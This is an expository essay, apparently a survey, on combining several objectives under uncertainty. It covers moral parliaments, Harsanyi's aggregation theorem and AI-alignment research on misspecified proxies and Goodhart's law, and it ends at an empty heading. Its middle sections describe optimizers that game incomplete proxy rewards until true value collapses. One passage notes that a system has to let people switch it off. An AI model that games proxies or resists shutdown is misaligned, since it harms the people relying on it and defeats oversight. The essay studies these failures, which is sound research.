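Newberry and Ord argue that maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to pick extremes, because only a narrow range of weights, if any, selects a compromise. The double trolley problem shows that the range is not always narrow, but a parliament can reach compromises that a weighted sum rejects. Suppose irrigation has 75% credence in the dam example. The weighted sum keeps the irrigation-first rules all year, which gives the value vector (10, 0). Delegates who expect a lottery between the two extreme policies anticipate (7.5, 2.5). Using the cautious rule only in winter yields (8, 5), which is better for both sides than the lottery.

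In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) make the bargaining more precise with a credence-weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximises a product of the theories' gains. If there are only two options and each theory's worst outcome is the fallback, the solution is a lottery with chances equal to the credences. If a middle option that scores 0.7 on both theories is added, it becomes the solution for credences between 30% and 70%. At 80% credence in one theory, the solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the middle option and a one-third chance of that theory's preferred extreme, whereas a weighted sum would choose that extreme outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged their approach inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

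In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores bargaining in which each theory starts with a share of the agent's resources equal to its credence. On a flat frontier, credences of 51% and 49% then yield scores of 0.51 and 0.49 without a lottery. If scores grow with the square of spending, the same division yields only 0.26 and 0.24, and both sides would gain by holding a lottery for the whole budget.

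The parliament's choices can go round in a circle, which is a serious defect. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A parliament that decides one issue at a time can also choose a series of actions that is worse by every theory's standards than another available series. Deciding everything at once would prevent this, but Newberry and Ord concede that a single decision covering a whole life would be too complex to offer much practical guidance.

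## Objectives with little or no weight

Every rule so far, from the weighted sum to the moral parliament, divides influence among the objectives on a list. An objective missing from the list has a weight of zero, and a rounded frontier does not protect it. On the strongly rounded frontier with q = 4, an objective with 1% of the weight still gets about 22% of its maximum score, and one with 0.01% gets about 5%. An objective with zero weight gets nothing, because the optimizer will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain on an objective with positive weight.

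### Attributes left out of the sum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who tells a robot only part of what they want. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and all of them use up limited resources, so they cannot all be high at once. The robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

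"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves (Theorem 1) that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. The robot could raise the proxy by spending those resources on an attribute it includes, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum. This argument works for a frontier of any shape.

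Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which makes the frontier rounded. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the designers leave them out of the proxy.

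Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with 3 on each measured attribute and 6 on each of the others. The table shows the attribute values as the system raises the proxy while keeping the attributes within each pair equal.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 6.00 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
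| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 6.00 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best balance | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Utility back at its starting level | 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18.0 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy first raises utility and then lowers it. Utility falls by almost four units over the last tenth of the proxy's rise. Final utility would be 17.3 with three attributes in the proxy and 10 with one.

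Including the other two attributes at the wrong weight does less damage than leaving them out. The final total is 15.5 when they have a tenth of their proper weight and 19.0 when they have half.

### When the loss has no limit

In the recommender, utility cannot fall below 14.1 because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or take utility below any chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any chosen level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

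*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, and the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer whose proxy counts only happiness ends at about (4.25, 0) if beauty cannot fall below 0. If beauty could fall to −100, the optimizer would end at about (4.32, −100), giving up another 100 units of beauty for 0.07 more units of happiness.

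This happens because each further unit of happiness takes more resources than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources that this takes. Their condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, given some further assumptions about how utility and resource use add up. Falling sensitivity also rounds a frontier, so the same property that protects an objective with a substantial weight makes it harmful to leave an objective out.

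On a flat frontier, leaving an objective out may do no harm. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and utility is x + 2y. Optimizing a proxy that includes only y leads to the best state, because true utility is also highest when everything goes into y.

Neth argues that the condition in Theorem 2 is too weak because it doesn't show that optimising a proxy makes things worse than they are now. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, optimising happiness alone raises the total from 4 to 4.25, but if both start at 3, it lowers the total from 6 to 4.25. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, even though proxies can fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

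Neth's replacement condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum now, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. If both hold, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it. Like Theorem 1, this result concerns where the process ends and doesn't estimate how soon the harm begins.

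### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies: the robot could hold every attribute missing from the proxy constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility, or the person could replace the proxy at regular intervals. Combining the two leads to the best state if, at each step, the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity. This result assumes diminishing returns and a convex set of feasible states.

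In the recommender, the attribute with the lowest value has the highest sensitivity. Starting from 3, 3, 6 and 6, the first proxy could contain ad revenue and diversity. Optimising it moves both to 5.24 and raises the total from 18 to 19.5. The second proxy would then contain engagement quality and well-being, which both move to 4.74, for a total of 19.97. Each proxy includes only two attributes, but the two rounds together cover all four.

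Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, questioned both the model and these remedies in their published reviews. One objected that the results depend heavily on assumptions the paper doesn't discuss enough, especially the assumption that utility and resource use rise with every attribute. As this reviewer paraphrased it, Theorem 2 nearly restates its premises. Some of the results also require utility to be a sum of separate terms, which the same reviewer called an incredibly strong assumption. Another reviewer doubted that a fixed list of numbers can capture human preferences at all.

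A third reviewer pointed out that holding missing attributes constant makes sense only if nothing but the robot changes the world. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the robot would have to keep cutting it back. The reviewer also noted that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing the true utility function, which the person could then just give to the robot. Neth similarly objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything they care about. The remedies do show that a proxy can always be incomplete without doing lasting harm, but only if someone knows what to add next.

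### Objectives that the others outweigh

An objective can also score 0 even when the optimizer gives it weight. Suppose the true objective has a weight of 0.3 and all scores run from 0 to 1. One outcome gives the true objective 0 and every other candidate objective 1, for a weighted sum of 0.70. A second outcome gives every objective 0.69, so its weighted sum is 0.69. If these are the only outcomes available, the optimizer chooses the first, even though the true objective scores 0.69 lower than in the second and the others score only 0.31 higher. A smooth, strongly rounded frontier would prevent this, because it would include outcomes that raise the true objective's score above 0 while barely lowering the other scores.

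In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski argues that a true objective needs more than half of the weight to be guaranteed any consideration, because in the worst case it could otherwise be completely sacrificed in this way. Demski explains in the comments why strong optimisation might find such outcomes. The candidates' ratings are mostly similar for familiar plans, on which people have already given feedback. They differ more for unfamiliar plans, which are much more numerous. A powerful search can therefore find a strange plan that most candidates rate extremely highly, so that the few that rate it very low are "out-voted".

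One commenter replied that the agent would ask for clarification before acting on a plan that scored very badly on even one plausible candidate objective. Demski answered that further questions eventually stop being worth asking, and that the available evidence may not distinguish between the remaining candidates. The agent then optimises whatever mixture of them is left.

### Steep losses and missing candidates

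Stuart Armstrong replies that steep losses in the true objective would limit such sacrifices. Suppose the first outcome in the example lacks a key feature and scores −1 on the true objective instead of 0. Its weighted sum falls to 0.40, below that of the compromise. The compromise still ranks higher if the true objective is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It then scores 0.845 on that objective, and its weighted sum is about 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the first outcome.

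Armstrong had worked through a larger case in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. An agent has a budget of 1,000 to divide among 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. People certainly care about five of them, and they care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. Some of the uncertain variables are "stiff" and take 40 times as much of the budget to raise.

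If the agent maximises the mean of the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If it maximises the expected mean of all 105 variables that matter, it spends something on the ordinary uncertain variables but almost nothing on the stiff ones. Armstrong then makes the score equal to the lowest of the 105 variables, so neglecting any of them is disastrous. With only a few stiff variables, the agent largely ignores them and accepts the risk that one matters. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that at least one matters is almost 99%, and the agent raises all 1,005 variables.

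The agent still maximises an expected score, and it protects variables that each have only a 10% chance of mattering. It protects them because of the scoring function, which Armstrong supplied along with a complete list of possible variables. One commenter doubted that an agent could handle all the variables that matter in practice.

Demski's deeper objection is to *realizability*, the assumption that the true objective is among the candidates. If it isn't, the true objective has no weight of its own, and more evidence need not lead the agent towards it. Demski also questions whether people have a single true utility function that the candidates could include.

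Armstrong agreed that the approach needs realizability. Armstrong uses a constructive process to define a person's preferences, so a large enough list contains the correct answer by definition. Demski thought methods that don't assume realizability would be more robust, partly because it may be impossible to make the list large enough.

A commenter suggested the weaker requirement that at least one candidate on the list veto each plan our actual preferences would veto. But a weighted sum gives no candidate a veto. If a plan scores 0.5 higher than the alternative under every other candidate, a candidate with a weight of 1% can block it only if the plan scores at least about 50 lower under that candidate.

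Armstrong later conceded, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, that the problem always remains if key variables are missing. If an AI's objective mentions only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two variables will make the AI care about happiness. Putting a variable in the wrong category has a similar effect, because an agent that treats a necessity as one more good to trade off may give it up entirely. Misjudging how many variables in a category matter usually does much less harm, because it only rescales part of the total. Steep losses therefore answer Demski's argument about weights well, but they don't protect a variable that the designer never thought of.

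### Stopping before the proxy does harm

The recommender's utility peaked partway through optimization, so its designers would have done better to stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) works out when an agent should stop optimizing a proxy reward that points in roughly the right direction. It represents each reward function as a direction in the polytope of occupancy measures. The angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions disagree, and at 0° they rank all policies identically.

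Inside the polytope, an agent that follows the steepest path moves straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if the directions of the two rewards are less than 90° apart. When the agent reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along that face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The agent turns again at each further face, so this risk grows as optimisation continues.

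Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grids, random decision processes and trees, using random true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. When they optimised the proxy all the way, the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments.

Their stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the agent's path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises by cos φ times its maximum rate per unit of distance. The true reward could be up to φ + θ away from the path, and it can fall once that sum exceeds 90°. This happens when cos φ drops below sin θ. The agent should therefore stop when

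proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × maximum possible gain.

With θ = 30°, it stops when the proxy is rising at less than half of its maximum rate.

In the recommender example, true utility weights four attributes equally and the proxy weights two of them equally, so the two directions are 45° apart. With θ = 45°, the rule stops the system exactly at the best balance, where utility is 20, although the exact match depends on the example's symmetry. With θ = 60°, the rule stops the system as soon as the spare resources run out, when utility is 19.5. If the designers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10°, the system would continue until utility had fallen to 16.4, below its starting level.

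In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any reward function within the angle would start to fall, even if most of the others are still rising. The rule suits cases where avoiding a decline matters more than reaching a high score. It also depends on the bound being correct, and a designer who has overlooked an objective is likely to underestimate the angle.

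Neth discusses a simpler version of the idea, which is to switch an AI system off when things start to get worse. This avoids estimating an angle, but someone has to notice the decline, and the system has to let people switch it off. The decline may also appear late or have another cause.

Later work found that small errors in a reward can have large effects when an agent acts over many steps. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal earns a large reward but is followed by a very long wait in an ordinary state. If a proxy also gives a small reward for a stepping stone towards the goal, when the correct weight is zero, the agent earns more proxy reward by staying on the stepping stone forever.

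Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a conclusion similar to the case for early stopping, but about limiting an agent's capability instead of its training. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent optimizing a fixed proxy that scores outcomes brings about catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true objective. Random behaviour is safe in their model, since an untrained humanoid robot, for example, would fall over. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, as in the middle rows of the recommender's table.

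### Proxies that are almost right

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst outcomes. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if optimising it ever more strongly always drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and optimisation method. A partially catastrophic proxy drives expected human value to some chosen level η or lower.

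In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, each with a value from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the proxy differs from human values in at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 shows that if human values vary between states but give no state a 1, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee whenever β allows even one wrong state. The proof raises the worst state's proxy value to 1, which makes that state the proxy's unique optimum.

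One example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. Humans value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1 is right about 75% of the settings, yet maximizing it causes a crash. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and one such error is enough to cause a crash.

Theorem 4.2 covers the case where people regard some states as perfect and their values take at least three different levels. A catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about every perfect state and one other state. If k of the n states are perfect, such a proxy exists exactly when β is at least (k + 1)/n. If the best railway setting had a value of 1, the proxy would have to be wrong about two of the four settings. In a continuous version of the model, a catastrophic proxy always exists however strict the test, because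 a spike at the worst state can be as narrow as necessary.

Cross and colleagues also extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to "tradeoff proxies", which increase with every attribute people care about but may trade one for another at the wrong rate. They prove that, if the set of feasible attribute values is bounded, a partially catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has a human value of η or less. Any point on the frontier, including one in a dent, can be the optimum of some tradeoff proxy, because the proxy need not be a weighted sum.

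One of their examples is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. A proxy can rise with both and still lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and ignore satisfaction completely. In the recommender, the worst point on the frontier puts everything into one attribute, for a total of 10. Maximizing a weighted sum that gives ad revenue a weight of 1 and the other three attributes 0.01 each yields a total of only 10.3. Leaving out two attributes and weighting the other two correctly yields 14.1.

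A tradeoff proxy at least leads to the Pareto frontier, so it never wastes resources, and how bad the result can be depends on the frontier's worst point. Fully catastrophic tradeoff proxies require an unusual feasible set, one with a point that dominates no other point and that no other point beats on every count.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the narrow spike as unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces, and the choice of distribution matters a lot. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the gap between a measure and the goal is normally distributed. When the gap follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's,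 they find that the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

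## Whether social choice under risk requires a weighted sum

On a flat or dented frontier, one of the extremes always scores at least as high on a weighted sum as any compromise, so someone who wants moderate choices might use a different rule. The main argument against switching comes from the economics of social choice, where a planner ranks policies that affect several people and have uncertain results. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that a planner who is rational about risk and respects unanimous preferences has to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities.

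### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. It assumes that the planner also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Finally, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner must be indifferent too, a condition called Pareto indifference. As Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, explain, the planner's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities,

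U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to choices. If the planner also prefers any lottery that someone prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive.

Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, but later authors supplied complete ones. The idea is easiest to see with two people, Ann and Bob. Pareto indifference means that the planner's score for a lottery can depend only on Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. Suppose the planner scores (0, 0) at 0, (1, 0) at 3 and (0, 1) at 2, where Ann's utility comes first. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. A planner who maximises expected utility must score this coin toss at 2.5, the average of 3 and 2. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the coin toss and a guaranteed outcome of (0.5, 0.5), so that outcome also scores 2.5.

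The same reasoning works for any probabilities. A lottery that yields (1, 0) with probability a, (0, 1) with probability b and (0, 0) otherwise gives Ann an expected utility of a and Bob an expected utility of b. The planner must score it 3a + 2b, which is 3 times Ann's expected utility plus 2 times Bob's.

If the frontier is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), this planner gives everything to Ann. With equal weights, every point on the line ties. A planner who maximizes a weighted sum never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes.

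Relaxing the unanimity condition slightly makes little difference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a planner violates the Pareto conditions by at most a fixed amount, the planner's utility stays within half that amount of some weighted sum. If that weighted sum scores a compromise and an extreme equally, the planner can prefer the compromise by at most the full amount.

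The theorem does not fix the weights. They depend on each person's utility scale, so they don't show on their own how much Ann's welfare counts. Mongin (1994) notes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Amartya Sen and others objected to using the theorem to argue for utilitarianism. One difficulty is that these utilities represent a person's choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off the person is.

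*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds axioms that fix the weights. The planner rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 (range normalisation) and adds them with equal weight. The planner can set the range using either the options on the current menu or all the options conceivable in the setting.

The choice between these can change which option wins. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce, four children get 1,001 toys each under option x and 1,000 under option y, while a fifth child dies under x and is cured under y. If the scale includes only x and y, x scores 4 and y scores 1, so the planner lets the child die. If it also includes options under which each of the other children would die, one extra toy adds very little, and y wins with a score of almost 5 to 4.

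### One agent with several values

A similar result applies to a person who cares about several things, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. *A fungibility theorem*, which credits the result to Stuart Armstrong, requires only that the person can mix policies, not that they already have a single utility function. For any two policies and any probability, there must be a policy whose score on every value is the average of the two policies' scores, weighted by that probability. Choosing between the two by lottery meets this condition.

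The theorem states that every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises

c₁V₁ + c₂V₂ + … + cₙVₙ

for some constants c that are not negative and not all zero. The proof is geometric. Mixing makes the achievable set convex, and no achievable point improves on a Pareto-optimal policy by every value. A straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two values, can therefore separate the achievable set from the region of such improvements. The slope of the line gives the weights.

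So a policy that maximises no weighted sum can be improved on according to every value. The dam controller that scored (6, 6) was an example, because a coin toss between two other policies scored (6.5, 6.5). The essay also treats the theorem as a reason not to split charitable donations. If a gift is too small to change what the next dollar achieves, the donor faces a flat frontier and should usually give the whole gift to one charity.

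A commenter objected that different situations may require different weights. Suppose an agent always picks the point where its two values have equal scores. On a straight frontier from (1, 0) to (0, 1), it picks (0.5, 0.5), which maximizes a weighted sum only if the weights are equal. On a straight frontier from (2, 0) to (0, 1), it picks (0.67, 0.67), which maximizes a weighted sum only if the second value has twice the weight of the first. Both choices are Pareto-optimal, but no single pair of weights makes both of them maximize the sum.

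The reply was that such an agent could do better by planning ahead. If the two frontiers are equally likely, the agent expects 0.58 on each value. It could instead give everything to the second value on the (1, 0) to (0, 1) frontier and hold a lottery with a two-thirds chance of (2, 0) on the other frontier. It would then expect 0.67 on each value. This plan maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights of 1 and 2.

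The commenter answered that the right weights still depend on how likely the agent thinks each situation is. The essay's addendum, which credits Wei Dai and others, accepts this but leaves open whether the agent should use its present beliefs or its earlier ones.

### One good and two claimants

The economist Peter Diamond challenged Harsanyi's theorem in 1967 with an example that Epstein and Segal retell. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, Ann and Bob. It can give the good to Ann, or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

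A planner who satisfies Harsanyi's premises and treats Ann and Bob equally must be indifferent between giving the good to Ann and tossing a fair coin to decide who gets it. This follows from the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, under which mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change their ranking. The planner is indifferent between giving the good to Ann and giving it to Bob. Mixing each of these equally with "give it to Ann" produces certainty for Ann in the first case and a fair coin toss in the second, so the planner must be indifferent between those as well.

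Courts have sometimes taken Diamond's side. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat. At his trial, Judge Baldwin held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, since only this would put people with equal rights on an equal footing.

### Judging by expectations

Epstein and Segal take an *ex ante* approach, which judges a policy by people's expectations before chance has decided the outcome. They keep the unanimity condition but weaken the planner's independence axiom. Under the weaker axiom, if the planner is indifferent between two lotteries, mixing them with probabilities of one third and two thirds must be as good as mixing them with the probabilities reversed, and likewise for other probabilities. They also add a preference for randomizing, which contradicts the original axiom. If the planner is indifferent between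 two lotteries but some people prefer one and some prefer the other, a fair coin toss between the two must be strictly better than either.

They prove that, with standard continuity and Pareto conditions, the planner's score must be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. It rises with each person's expected utility and is strictly quasi-concave, so the midpoint between two equally good combinations is better than both. Their symmetric example, written for two people, is

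W = λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 1 this would be the square of U₁ + U₂, which ranks policies as an equally weighted sum does. At λ = 0.5, giving the good to Ann scores 0.5 and tossing a coin scores 0.75.

This rule also responds smoothly to small differences between the claimants. If Ann would gain 10% more than Bob from the good, an equally weighted sum gives it to her for certain, whereas the best lottery under this rule with λ = 0.5 gives her a 55% chance. She gets the good for certain under this rule only if she would gain at least twice as much as Bob.

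The standard objection is that the planner would never stop tossing coins. Once Ann has won the toss, the planner must again choose between giving her the good and holding another lottery, and the lottery again ranks higher under the rule. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*, because the planner makes a plan and later wants to abandon it.

Epstein and Segal answer that the planner should consider the chance Bob has already had. In their example, the government has one unit of health and two units of money to distribute. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The planner maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7.

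Suppose Ann wins the health. If the planner applies the product rule afresh, it now prefers to give Bob all the money, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. Counting the case in which Bob would have won changes the score to

U₁U₂ + 12U₁ + 2U₂,

where U₁ is Ann's utility. The original plan now scores 172 and giving Bob all the money scores 156, so the planner keeps its plan. The price of this consistency is that two situations with identical people, goods and prospects can call for different choices because of lotteries held in the past.

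Harsanyi also objected that nature already distributes talents and circumstances by lottery, so an official lottery adds nothing. Epstein and Segal reply that their rule doesn't require a second lottery after nature's. Most people would see no moral gain in randomly redistributing genes, for example, and the rule can be consistent with that view if the planner's weights reflect the chances everyone had before birth.

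Remembering past lotteries does not remove another problem, which *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) illustrates with climate change. In one of two possible scenarios, the high latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. If each region's expected welfare stays the same, an ex ante rule rates the change as harmless, even though it would rate the outcome as much worse than no change whichever scenario occurred.

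### Judging by outcomes

Fleurbaey takes an *ex post* approach, which judges a policy by the outcomes that may result. The planner converts each outcome into its *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and maximises the expected value of this equivalent. One way to calculate the equivalent is to average the square roots of people's welfare and square the result. If Ann has 4 and Bob has 0, the average square root is 1, so the outcome is only as good as both having 1.

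Without the conversion back to a common welfare level, a planner who maximised the expected sum of square roots would be too cautious about risks that everyone shares. Suppose a coin toss gives both Ann and Bob 4 or both of them 0. They end up equal either way, and each values the gamble at 2. The planner would value it at 1 each, and so could reject it when both of them prefer it, without making them any more equal.

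The table compares four rules. An entry of x means the rule ranks the option equal to both people having welfare x for certain.

| Rule | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Coin toss for who gets 4, the other gets 0 | Both get 1.5 | Coin toss: both get 4 or both get 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Epstein and Segal, λ = 0.5 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Expected sum of square roots | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
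| Fleurbaey, with square roots | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Only Epstein and Segal's rule ranks tossing a coin for the 4 above giving it to Ann outright. Fleurbaey's rule ranks the two equally, because one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0 either way. It also ranks 1.5 each above the coin toss, although Ann and Bob would both choose the toss, which gives each an expected 2. Fleurbaey's rule keeps expected utility for the planner but gives up this part of the unanimity condition.

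Fleurbaey defends the violation by pointing out that the planner knows the toss will produce one winner and one loser, but not who they will be. If Ann and Bob knew how the coin would land, one of them would oppose the toss. Their agreement therefore depends on ignorance, and Fleurbaey argues that it deserves less respect than the preferences they would have if informed.

A more serious problem is that the planner can no longer assess one group's choices separately. Suppose Bob is sure to get 2, and Ann can choose between a sure 2 and a coin toss for 4 or 0. Ann is indifferent, but with square roots her gamble scores 1.71 and the sure option scores 2.00, because the gamble makes her unequal to Bob. Even if Bob is already dead, how well he lived can affect whether the planner approves of Ann taking a risk.

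Fleurbaey shows that trying to avoid this leads back to a weighted sum. Suppose the planner must respect the preferences of any group whose members all face the same risk, as long as everyone else's welfare is certain and unaffected. Consider these three options, with equal chances of heads and tails:

| Option | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles alone | (4.01, 2.00) | (0.01, 2.00) |
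| Nobody gambles | (2.00, 2.00) | (2.00, 2.00) |
| Both gamble together | (2.99, 2.99) | (0.99, 0.99) |

Ann prefers gambling alone to not gambling, because she expects 2.01 instead of 2. Bob is unaffected, so the planner must agree with her. Both prefer not gambling to gambling together, because each expects only 1.99 from the shared gamble. The planner must therefore rank Ann's solo gamble above the shared one. But whichever way the coin lands, the shared gamble gives almost the same total and divides it equally, so a planner with any real aversion to inequality would rank the shared gamble higher.

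Fleurbaey proves that any rule that avoids such conflicts must rank options by a weighted sum of expected utilities, except when breaking ties. The proof assumes only that the planner never ranks an option above one that is sure to turn out better, not that the planner maximises expected utility.

One can also keep all of Harsanyi's premises and still prefer Diamond's coin toss. Fleurbaey notes John Broome's view that fairness can be part of people's utilities. If losing a fair toss is worth 0.2 more to the loser than being passed over, total utility is 1.2 with the toss and 1 if the good is simply given to Ann. The weighted sum then favours the toss, but only because the description of each outcome now includes how it came about.

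### Planners that randomise or withhold judgment

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) combines people's choices instead of their utilities. In its example, 90% of one group and 30% of an equally large group prefer option a to option b. If everyone gets a utility of 0 from b, and either 1 from a if they prefer it or −1 if they don't, a has the higher total and the planner always chooses it. If the second group's utilities are three times as large, b has the higher total, and data on people's choices cannot settle which scale is right.

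Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey require that any linear statement true of every group's choice probabilities also be true of the planner's. Here at least 10% of each group would choose b, so the planner must choose b at least 10% of the time. They prove that the planner must then use a weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities. With equal weights, the planner chooses a 60% of the time. This is still a weighted sum, but of probabilities, so a small change in the weights changes the planner's choice probabilities only slightly.

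Harsanyi's premises also require everyone to be able to compare any two lotteries. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) allows people to be undecided. Each person has a set of utility functions and considers one lottery at least as good as another only if all of these functions agree. The planner also has a set of utility functions. If nobody considers lottery A at least as good as lottery B, the planner cannot either.

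Kurata and Nakamura prove that the planner's set must then include a weighted sum for every combination of individual utility functions, provided that everyone's functions agree about at least one pair of outcomes. If Ann and Bob each have two utility functions, the planner needs a weighted sum for each of the four combinations. A planner with several weighted sums may be unable to rank a compromise against an extreme. For example, if its weight on Ann ranges from 40% to 60%, giving her everything on a flat frontier scores between 0.4 and 0.6, while an even split scores 0.5, so the planner is allowed but not required to choose the even split.

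### Persons and hypotheses

Diamond's objection depends on Bob's having a claim to the good. Rival hypotheses about the objective are different, because at most one of them is correct. If the left square is the correct objective for Armstrong's robot, turns on the right square are worth nothing, and leaving it empty wrongs nobody. Ignoring travel, a coin toss between the squares gives the true objective an expected 50 of 100 turns, compared with 51 for following the more probable hypothesis. The coin toss therefore loses an expected turn without giving anyone the fair chance that a toss between people would give.

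The same applies to choosing each objective with a probability equal to its credence. With credences of 60% and 40%, this picks the right objective 52% of the time, compared with 60% for always following the more probable one.

The ex post concern with inequality doesn't carry over either. When Ann gets the good, Bob goes without, but when an optimizer puts everything into one candidate objective, the result is a single true score that may be high or zero. An agent may dislike that risk, but that is risk aversion, not a concern for fairness between the candidates.

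Weights on people and weights on hypotheses also have different sources. How much Ann's welfare should count is an ethical question, while the weight on a hypothesis is a credence, which should change with the evidence.

Treating people's interests as rival hypotheses about the right objective can be a mistake. The dam's programmer, for example, treats irrigation and flood safety as rival candidates. If farmers and shore residents both have legitimate claims, the right objective includes both groups, and the programmer did not include it among the candidates. Diamond's and Fleurbaey's arguments then apply to how that objective should balance the two groups.

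### Agreement before the credences are known

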